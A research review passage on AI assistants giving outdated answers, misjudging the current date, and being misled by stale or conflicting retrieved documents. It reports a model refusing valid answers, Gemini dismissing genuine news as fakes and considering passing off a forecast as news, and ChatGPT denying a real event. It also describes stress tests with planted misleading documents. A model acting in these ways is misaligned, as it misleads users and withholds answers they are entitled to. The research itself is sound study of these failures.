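None of these studies gives a rate for outdated answers. The EBU and BBC call outdated information "one of the most common issues" they found with accuracy, but don't give a number. They found significant accuracy issues in 20% of answers, which is a rough upper limit on the share that were seriously outdated. The true share could be higher, because some journalists may have graded an outdated answer as a problem of context or sourcing.

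The audit allows an estimate for one question about an office-holder, "Who is the Pope?" The EBU and BBC list the six questions whose answers most often had significant issues other than sourcing, with rates of 38% or more, and the six whose answers had them least often, with rates of 18% or less. The Pope question was one of the 30 asked and appears in neither list, so its rate should lie between 18% and 38%. With 23 sets of questions and four assistants, there were up to 92 answers, so about 17 to 35 of them would have had such an issue. Some of these may have had faults other than naming the former pope, but there are few other ways to get such a simple question badly wrong. The change of pope, one of the most widely reported events of the year, had happened a month earlier.

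That range doesn't apply to news questions in general. The share of stale answers is the share of questions whose correct answer has changed, multiplied by how often the assistant gives the old answer to those questions. The pope had just changed, for example, while Elon Musk's birthplace can't change. If one question in ten concerned a recent change and an assistant gave the old answer to a third of those questions, only about 3% of all its answers would be stale. When an audit combines both kinds of question in a single accuracy rate, readers can't tell whether an assistant handles change well or was rarely asked about it.

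The studies of AI Overviews help even less with this. SimpleQA deliberately excludes facts that change, and most of the claims that Xu and colleagues counted as unsupported are a different kind of error. Any claim that an Overview copied correctly from an outdated page would be among the 89.0% they counted as supported. Google also shows fewer Overviews on some subjects where facts change quickly. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of the political searches, compared with 39.9% of the science searches. Laboratory experiments can measure how often a model repeats an outdated document it is given, but not how often a live search returns one.

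The broadcasters' figures are also becoming outdated, because they describe products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced those models. Researchers could get a better count by listing offices that had recently changed hands, asking each assistant the same questions about them every week, and saving the cited pages along with the answers. The results could show how long assistants keep giving the old name after a change, and how often a stale page was responsible.

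## Systems that have the current date wrong

On 28 May 2025, Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* reported that Google's AI Overviews answered the question "Is it 2025?" with the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. A system that has the current date wrong can treat an old page as current, or dismiss a true report because the report's date seems to be in the future.

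### Google's AI Overviews in May 2025

A Reddit user found the error, and Android Authority's staff reproduced it. The answers varied. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI push overshadowed by an awkward date error* describes tests by Wired in which one Google AI Overview gave the year as 2024 but added that it was 2025 in parts of New Zealand and Russia.

On Thursday 29 May, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) tested Google's answers about the day of the week. Google correctly gave the date as 29 May but called it a Wednesday. 29 May was a Wednesday in 2024, so the system had probably combined the right day and month with the wrong year. But another Overview correctly gave Friday as the next day, and one answered that it both was and was not 2025. One of the Wednesday answers cited a source, but the link opened Google's home page, which had no date on it.

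By 30 May the Overview gave the right year, though the source it cited kept changing, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). Google had also stopped using a "Show more" button to hide the warning that AI responses may include mistakes. The company said it was working on an update for "this type of issue" but gave no cause.

The wrong year could have come from the model's training data or from old web pages. The answer about New Zealand and Russia suggests that the source was a web page, because it was roughly true around midday GMT on 31 December 2024, when those places had reached the new year and most of the world had not. An article written for that New Year's Eve would have been out of date within a day. This is a guess, since nobody has published the pages behind that answer.

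### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. He showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, and it called them AI-generated fakes, citing small details in Google's image thumbnails as evidence. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account.

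Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool, and Gemini 3 accepted the date once he switched it on. He also suspected that his early version had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024. One possible reason the model accepted search results after rejecting Karpathy's articles is that a user can forge an article more easily than a page of search results.

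Supplying the date did not always help. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and this summary treated her newsletter as fiction set in an imagined future and GPT-5, an OpenAI model already on sale, as unreal. None of this was apparent from the edits. In the quoted account, Blair does not mention whether search was on. Another user reported that the model often doubted the year while he was programming, and sometimes doubted the results of its web searches.

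*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports examples that a user collected in February 2026, with search on and the date correct. Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had written that the news pages it found "screams alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning on a question about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 as speculative. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered writing a forecast and presenting it as news.

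The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem in these cases was wasted computation. The examples come from one person's account, so they don't show how often a true page fails to influence an answer.

An earlier model had caused more practical trouble. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the model kept attributing a technical fault to a wrong date in the computer's settings. The date was evidently right, so changing it would not have fixed the fault.

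### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several AI products about the capture. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the capture. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, published the same day, reports that Claude and Google's product had the news right.

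ChatGPT had probably not searched the web. Wired called ChatGPT's answer "expected behavior" for a model whose training data ended in September 2024, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. On 5 January, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably in the software that decides whether to search. Marcus got correct answers within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. Either explanation could account for the change, and OpenAI has not published the records that could show which is correct.

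A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different reason, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it, which may have left it with old information. Perplexity's answer stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". CJR accepts this as technically accurate, but the date qualifies only the claim about his office, and the answer also denied any invasion without giving a date.

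Here ChatGPT rejected a true statement in the user's question, probably without having seen any true pages, whereas in the Gemini 3 cases the model rejected true pages. The two errors can have the same cause, because a model that treats the year as 2024 may be less likely to search for what happened in 2026.

### Where a model's "now" comes from

A language model has no clock, so unless a developer supplies the date or a tool to look it up, the model can only infer the current date from its training text, most of which describes the world before the training cutoff.

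Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they also had models complete phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating 1960 as past, while "is" or "will" puts the year in the present or future. They defined the year implied by the verbs as

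the first year y for which p(past tense | y) < p(present or future tense | y)

In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

The researchers then tried to change the date the models assumed by stating a year in the system prompt, using 351 different years from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained to use such a prompt named the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2005, for example, the model named 2005 but completed the phrases as if it were 2020. Larger models did not reliably avoid this mismatch. Qwen3.5-27B, which did best on verbs among them, named every year correctly, but its verbs matched the stated year only 53% of the time.

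This could explain why Gemini 3 can have the right date in its prompt and still treat 2026 as hypothetical. The evidence is indirect, because van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini and measured only verb tenses, not whether a model treats a news report as true. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, lists a similar failure in which models give more weight to information seen often in training than to a date the user has given.

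A model's estimate of when its knowledge ends can also be too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates models give with those their makers give. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 where Anthropic gives January 2025, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 where Anthropic gives August 2023. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. The current date a model assumes can therefore be earlier than the end of its training data, which is already months old when the model is released.

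### The cup final with a right and a wrong date

In the earlier example, Estmere won the final on 14 June 2026, a year after Harwick won. A draft published by mistake on 12 June names Harwick as the winner.

| | Assumed date is right | Assumed date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The final is over** (question asked on 1 July 2026) | The system accepts the match report: Estmere won | The system assumes September 2025, takes the report for fiction or a forecast, and names Harwick |
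| **The final is still to come** (question asked on 13 June 2026) | The system rejects the draft: nobody has won yet | The system assumes 15 June, takes the draft for a report, and names Harwick |

The same wrong answer can come from rejecting a true page or accepting a false one. Rejecting a true page is more likely, because training makes the assumed date too early. A date that is too late would usually need another fault, such as a badly set clock or a confusion of time zones. A system that assumed September 2025 on the day before the final would still correctly treat the match as unplayed.

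The answers in the middle column depend on the system both having the current date and using it. The chatbot that announced a Super Bowl result early in 2024 had the correct date but said the game had been played the day before. Comparing the draft's publication date with the event date shows that the draft was written before the event, even if the system has the current date wrong.

That comparison doesn't help with the true report in the upper right cell, because its publication date and event date agree and both are later than the date the system assumes. Either the page's date or the system's date is wrong, and it is hard to tell which from one page. If twenty unrelated sites all have dates in 2026, the system's date is much more likely to be wrong, and a well-designed system would correct it before judging the pages.

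### How often models reject correct evidence

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models documents about official advice that had changed. Six open models answered 87 medical questions with a document giving the current advice. Four answered all 87 correctly, and the other two answered 86 correctly. With the document, each model correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions it had not answered correctly without it. The models therefore very rarely rejected correct evidence outright.

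However, the test made it easy for the models to accept the document. The prompt told them to follow it wherever it conflicted with what they already knew, and a change in medical advice is less surprising than the capture of a president. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model with search rejects true news from after its training.

Models expressed much more doubt when Ahmed and colleagues asked them to judge the document instead of answering the question. The researchers gave two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, each piece of advice with its date and the date of the question, and asked them to label the advice current, superseded or uncertain. The Llama model labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. The Qwen model labelled most of the outdated ones uncertain.

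Llama flagged every outdated document, but it also flagged many current ones. If one retrieved document in ten were outdated, Llama would flag about 10 outdated and 40 current documents in every hundred, so four out of five warnings would be false. A system that discarded everything Llama flagged would lose nearly half of its current documents.

### Why an instruction to be sceptical can backfire

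An instruction such as "be sceptical of surprising claims" has a similar weakness. To a model trained on data up to 2024, a hoax about a president's capture and a true report of one are both surprising. Unless the model can tell them apart some other way, more scepticism makes it reject more of both. When ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, it warned of misinformation, which would have been sensible if the story had been false.

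Tests of when models decline to answer provide some evidence of this pattern. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources and correctly declined to answer. But models also declined when a valid answer was possible, which agrees with an earlier study in which Claude did so more than the other models tested. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes models that, after seeing irrelevant documents, refuse questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

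The trade-off between resisting false documents and accepting accurate ones can sometimes be avoided. *RAG-Stress* compared its strict instruction to trust the documents with a softer one that let models overrule the documents using what they already knew. Across three sets of questions and fifteen systems, the softer instruction reduced the rate at which a false document displaced a correct answer by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. In a smaller test with 500 questions and two models, it did not clearly reduce useful corrections from accurate documents.

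That result may not apply to recent news. The questions in *RAG-Stress* mostly concern settled facts, where a model's prior knowledge is often right. For events after training, that knowledge is missing or out of date, so a model allowed to rely on it is more likely to give the old answer.

A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested the narrower step of teaching models that their knowledge will be months old when people use them, so search results will look surprising. This should make models less likely to reject accurate results. It could also make them more likely to believe a leaked obituary, unless they are trained to compare dates and look for other reports of the death.

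## One outdated document against a model that knows the answer

The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested almost always accepted current official advice when a document supplied it. The models often accepted outdated advice too, even on questions they had answered correctly without a document. The researchers call this failure stale-document poisoning, after attacks in which someone plants false documents for a retrieval system to find. The outdated advice in their test, however, was written in good faith and had once been correct.

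### Questions whose official answer has changed

The benchmark contains 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose official answer has changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One such change came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision and ended four decades of judges deferring to federal agencies. Doctors also once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but the advice on this has since changed.

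The researchers used dated official sources to derive a current answer and an old answer to each question, with a short statement supporting each answer. They saved copies of the source pages for law, software and policy. For medicine, their software captured only 39 of the 87 pages, because the other sites blocked it or were unavailable. This makes the sources hardest to check for the medical questions, which produced the highest error rates.

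Models do need documents for questions like these. Without documents, twelve models scored only 61% to 90% on the 87 recent medical changes, compared with 88% to 100% on a separate set of 33 changes that were already years old. The recent questions may also be harder for other reasons.

### The poisoning rate

To measure the harm from an outdated document, Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without one. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, then asked those again with the outdated statement in the prompt. The poisoning rate P is the share of these answers that the model then got wrong:

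P(m) = (1 / |E(m)|) × Σ 1[a(m, q, d) ≠ y*]

Here m is the model, and E(m) is the set of questions it answers correctly alone. The sum runs over that set, a(m, q, d) is the model's answer to question q when given outdated document d, and y* is the current answer. The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For example, GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly alone and got 74 of them wrong when given the outdated statement, so its P for medicine is 74/83, or 89%.

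P excludes questions the model would have missed anyway, so a high rate can't simply mean that the model didn't know the answers. The errors also seem unlikely to come from adding a document regardless of its content, since none of the correct medical answers became wrong when the researchers supplied current advice instead.

P slightly overstates how often a model adopted the old advice, because it counts unclear answers as wrong. In one set of results, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, got 35 of 53 answers wrong, and 32 of those clearly repeated the old advice. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of those about platform policy.

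### Neutral wording and an instruction to follow the document

The wording around the outdated statement made a large difference. The neutral version gave the old advice after the heading "Retrieved documentation from" and a year. Another version called the documentation "most current". Some prompts also told the model to use the documentation and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". Ahmed and colleagues tested both versions with and without this instruction on medical questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

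| Heading | Instruction to follow | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

Under the neutral heading, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none. Calling the documentation "most current" had a clear effect only on Qwen, and only without the instruction.

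These rates are for medicine. In the other three subjects, Llama lost 15% to 17% of its correct answers with neutral wording, and Qwen lost 29% to 44%. In law, the strongest wording raised Llama's rate only from 17% to 20%.

The researchers also ran the strongest wording, with both the "most current" heading and the instruction, on larger versions of the two models.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
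|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |

The rates run from 17% to 91%, but every rate above 62% comes from medicine. The larger models were no safer overall, because they lost more of their correct medical answers than the small models did, but fewer of their correct software answers.

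GPT-5.5, a much newer model, followed a similar pattern, probably under the same instruction. It lost 89% of its correct answers in medicine (95% confidence interval 81% to 94%), but 26% in law (12 of 46), 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The software and platform policy samples are too small to give a useful rate.

The strongest wording may not test a model's judgement at all, since a model that followed the outdated statement was obeying the developer, and the heading wrongly described that statement as the most current. The rates under the neutral wording are better evidence of what a model does when left to decide. But the neutral wording printed in the paper gives the year of the advice and not the date of the question, so the model had to work out for itself whether anything had changed since.

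Ordinary developers' prompts probably fall between these extremes. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) based its standard prompt on templates from two popular programming libraries. The prompt reads "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question" and doesn't specify what to do if the context conflicts with what the model has learned.

### Telling a model to trust or distrust its documents

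Such instructions also affect newer models. *RAG-Stress* compared strict and soft instructions on general questions, then on questions from the US medical licensing exam. For the exam questions, the researchers edited a passage to support a wrong option and counted how often it displaced a correct answer.

| System | Strict: documents come first | Soft: own knowledge may override them |
|---|---|---|
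| GPT-5.6 | 21% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 8% |
| Four small open models, average | 40% | 23% |
| Four models trained to use search, average | 50% | 40% |

The soft instruction helped every system, but it helped the search-trained models least. Training a model to rely on search results may make instructions less effective at reducing that reliance, although these models differ from the rest in other ways too. The instructions still differed in effect when they were reworded, so the difference doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

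GPT-5.6 lost far fewer correct medical answers in this test than GPT-5.5 did when shown outdated advice. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one possible reason is that the outdated advice, unlike a wrong exam option, was once official and probably appears many times in the training data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) offers some support for this, as it tested four open models and found that in about 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, they preferred an older fact but could produce the newer one when given a cue about the time. An outdated document may therefore be reinforcing an answer the model already leans towards.

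Misleading documents can still cause wrong answers when the model has been warned about them. *When Context Misleads* (2026) instructed models to put the correct answer first and to treat possibly misleading context with scepticism. One model still fell from 92.8% correct without documents to 36.0% with misleading ones. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) added an excerpt from a supposed question-and-answer page in which either a professor or "my dog" suggested an answer. It then added a sentence warning the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on it. Even with the warning, a wrong suggestion from the professor multiplied a Qwen model's odds of choosing that answer by about 5.6 on average, and one from the dog multiplied them by 2.7.

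Ahmed and colleagues found a similar result without a warning from the developer. Llama-3.1-8B labelled every outdated medical statement superseded. Yet when a separate prompt told it to follow the documentation, it repeated the old advice on 32 of 53 questions it could answer correctly on its own. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the old advice on 33 of 49 questions where it had labelled the statement "uncertain".

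This evidence is weaker than it looks. Llama also mislabelled many current statements, so its label didn't show that it recognised the particular change. The labels and answers also came from separate conversations, so the labels couldn't affect the answers. For that to happen, a developer would have to put both in the same prompt.

### One-line statements and older models

The "documents" in these tests are single statements written to a template. A real page would have a publisher, an explanation and perhaps a notice that newer guidance exists. These details could make a model more or less likely to accept old advice, though earlier research suggests that fuller text is often more persuasive.

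*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with another and found that models often gave the answer they had memorised. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that these edits were too clumsy to be convincing. One edit made London the capital of the US in a passage that still mentioned the Washington Monument. When they instead had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the false answer, models readily followed it. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time in the 2021 study, but followed the document 96% of the time in the 2023 study.

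A document's content, as well as its style, affects whether a model accepts it. Wu and colleagues altered facts in documents for 1,294 questions and found that GPT-4o gave up 61% of its correct answers, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. All the models were less likely to accept an altered value the further it was from the truth. In one example, GPT-4o repeated a document's false maximum dose for a drug when theSOURCE figure was changed from 30 to 45 milligrams, but not when it was changed to 300. Outdated advice is not so obviously wrong, since experts once gave it.

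Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested newer models with longer documents. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a plausible wrong answer. When given the article, the five models gave that wrong answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others.

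So the short format and the age of the models probably don't explain the effect, although Luo and colleagues used invented claims rather than outdated ones. Across their documents and two older sets of false evidence, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict, so a user may learn little about it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models noted it more often in their reasoning, which many products hide, than in their answers. When the researchers gave the models realistic writing tasks instead of multiple-choice questions, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

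Some of these answers, most visibly those from Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the conflict and then adopted the false claim anyway. Both happened in the same response, whereas Ahmed and colleagues collected separate labels.

### The same evidence at two dates

In the main poisoning test, the current and outdated statements recommend different things, so their content could affect the result as well as their age. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources establish the date the old advice stopped applying (the validity boundary). They showed a model the same old advice twice, changing only the date of the question, from one when the advice still applied to one when newer advice had replaced it. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

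The applicability gap G measures how much the change of date affected the choice:

G(m) = R(m, valid) − R(m, superseded)

R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer, and G is how much R falls after the advice is replaced. If a model gives the old answer to all 50 questions while the advice is valid and to 43 after it is replaced, G is 1.00 − 0.86, or 0.14. A perfect model has a G of 1, and a model that ignores the date has a G of 0.

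The researchers tried three versions of the prompt. One gave only the dates, another added a sentence saying when the advice stopped applying, and the third put that information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

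When given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 questions, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 7. When given the boundary, Qwen switched in all 50, whether the boundary was presented as a sentence or a table. Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

The low scores for dates alone are less serious than they look. Some medical advice stays current for decades, so dating the advice to 2015 and the question to 2024 doesn't show whether the advice has been replaced. The model would need to have learned when the change happened. A low G also doesn't prove that a model followed outdated advice, because a model that gave the current answer on both dates would score 0 too.

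The high scores also need caution, because the prompt states the boundary and the model only has to compare two dates. It has two answers to choose from, so ruling out the old one leaves the current one. In an ordinary conversation, a model that identifies its only document as expired still has to supply the current answer from its training or search for it. The test therefore shows that large models can apply a stated boundary, which is useful, but not that they could replace the outdated advice unaided.

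A stated boundary also helps only if it is right. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. For each standard, the models saw the title, date and abstract of the old version and of its replacement. With only these texts, GPT-5.5 caught the error in 23 of 24 answers that cited a replaced standard. They then added a line from an incomplete record that omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 caught only 9 of the errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to 1.

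The models still had both texts, so the extra line made them worse at a task they could already do. Catches also fell when the line stated only the true fact that the record contained no replacement. Presenting the record as an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but also brought back some false alarms.

### Swapping the date inside the model

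Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the date affects the answer inside the two larger models. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it revises through a series of layers. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. They copied the numbers at the date's position from the prompt where the advice was valid into the one where it was outdated, then checked whether the model's preference changed.

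The output shifted towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2,500. The same kind of swap at the document's date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

This part of the result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers made the swap at the very start of the model, where the numbers represent little more than the date itself. The swap was therefore much like changing the date in the prompt, which shifted the scores by almost exactly the same amounts, 23.07 and 7.78.

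By layer 39 of Llama-3.1-70B, about 75% of the date's effect had reached the point where the model chooses its answer. In Qwen2.5-72B, 80% had arrived by layer 63. Most of the early contribution came from attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. The same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. No mechanism dedicated to time was found, so the models seem to handle expired advice with a general ability to compare things.

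These experiments used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer at both dates. They are better evidence of how a model succeeds than of why it fails when nobody states the boundary.

To correct these failures, the researchers calculated the typical difference between a Qwen model's internal numbers for current statements and for superseded ones. They then added that difference to the model's internal numbers as it answered questions when given an outdated document. This restored the correct answer to at most 2 of 14 medical questions and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than adding random numbers of the same size.

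### Ranking newer documents first

A system could instead try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and used a formula to re-rank the four closest matches:

s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d)

The term cos(d, q) measures how similar document d is in meaning to question q. The recency score r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier advice.

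A newer document doesn't always rank higher. Suppose the index covers 1985 to 2025. A document from 2024 has a recency score of 0.975, and one from 2019 has 0.85. The formula halves this difference, so the newer document gains only about 0.06. The older one still ranks higher if its similarity score is more than 0.125 greater and neither document has replacement language.

With correct dates, re-ranking reduced the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

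| Subject and model | Ranked by similarity | Re-ranked, correct dates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | −10.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | −9.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | −4.6 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | −9.2 |

More than half of the answers were still wrong after re-ranking. The paper calls these figures poisoning rates, but they are consistent with a count over all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the model would have missed without a document, so they are not directly comparable with P. In an earlier, idealised test, a simple preference for recent documents had looked far more effective, cutting GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none.

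When the researchers gave the documents wrong dates, the formula never chose the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. When they removed the dates, three of the four combinations improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Tao and colleagues found that dates are often missing from search results.

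## Search-equipped models facing conflicting pages

Ahmed and colleagues gave each model one outdated statement and nothing to compare it with. A real search usually returns several pages, some of which disagree. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published TREK, a set of tests of how models handle such results. They found that leading models often receive the right page and still answer incorrectly because of the other pages.

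### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A wrong answer can come from a badly worded query, a search engine that missed the right page, or a model that misread or ignored it. To separate these causes, Hu and colleagues use questions with a known answer and at least one web page that supports it, called the gold page. They run two tests on each wrong answer.

The retrieval test checks whether the search found the evidence, starting with software that looks for the gold page's address among the results. If the address is missing, another language model identifies the deciding fact in the gold page and looks for it in the pages the search did return. If none of them contains it, the same model checks the queries. The error counts as a search failure if the queries were sensible, and as a failure before the search if they named the wrong person or year.

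The post-retrieval test reruns the original model with only the gold pages. If the model still answers incorrectly, the researchers label the failure "interpretation", which covers mistakes such as misreading a table. If it answers correctly, they run it once more with the gold pages mixed in with everything the original search returned. A wrong answer then counts as "distraction", because the model answered correctly without the extra pages.

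Suppose an assistant says that Harwick holds the cup. It changes its answer to Estmere when given only the report of Estmere's win, but goes back to Harwick when the report comes with a dozen other search results, because they distract it.

The post-retrieval test runs even when the retrieval test has found a fault, so one wrong answer can have two causes. Human reviewers checked 94 failures and agreed closely with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.930, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the procedure apparently runs each condition only once, and a model's answer to the same question may vary between attempts, so some of the failures labelled as distraction could be due to chance.

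### Live search on 144 questions

The questions all have answers that change quickly, and they came from three existing collections. FreshQA, which *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced, supplied 49. It has 600 questions on fast-changing facts and false premises, and its makers promised to keep the answers up to date. Another 31 came from InfoDeepSeek, a collection for testing models that search in several steps. The remaining 64 came from a harder set in *SealQA* (2025). Pham, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that set's questions to draw conflicting or unhelpful search results, and revised each one until several models failed it.

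These are the scores of seven of the models, all set to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Without search | With search | SealQA questions only, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
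| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 10.9% |

The scores depend on the search tool as well as the model. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than its score without search. The researchers had Gemini search through OpenAI's tool because Google's hides its results, so Gemini's score doesn't reflect the performance of Google's own product.

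Pham and colleagues had also found that adding Google results to the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, lowered its accuracy on their 254 harder questions from 22.4% to 11.0%. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change quickly.

Hu and colleagues then examined why the two best systems they tested failed. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a post-retrieval error and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction caused most of the post-retrieval errors, though interpretation errors became more common on the harder questions.

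These percentages come from small samples. The percentages and their significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the two systems gave 43 and 51 wrong answers. The researchers excluded cases where the answer key or the grader was at fault, which probably explains much of the difference. In 76% of the cases with a faulty answer key, the true answer had changed since the key was written. The scores in the table still use the old keys, so they probably understate the models' accuracy a little.

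The live test also includes a difficulty that most users would not meet. For the FreshQA and SealQA questions, the prompt told models to answer as of a particular year and to read words like "latest" accordingly. That year was 2025 or earlier for 92 of the 113 questions, but the models were searching the web in 2026, so a model could go wrong by relying on a page that was too new.

### Why earlier tests reward picking the newest page

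Live search results change from day to day, so researchers need a fixed set of pages for each question to repeat a test exactly and control which misleading pages appear. Two earlier benchmarks provided such sets, but nearly all the misleading pages in both were older than the gold page.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the *HoH* test by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed. A language model then wrote a question for each change, with the old and new answers, producing 96,124 questions. The misleading passage for each question is an earlier version of the article that contains the answer, so the correct passage is always the newer of the two.

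LongSeal, the part of SealQA that comes with fixed pages, mixes one page that supports the correct answer with up to 50 others that look relevant. To vary the dates, Pham and colleagues added ten pages per question from a search limited to pages from before 2023. They also had a model remove any other page from which a reader could work out the correct answer. The test needs this step, but it probably removed more new pages than old ones, because recent pages are more likely to contain the current answer.

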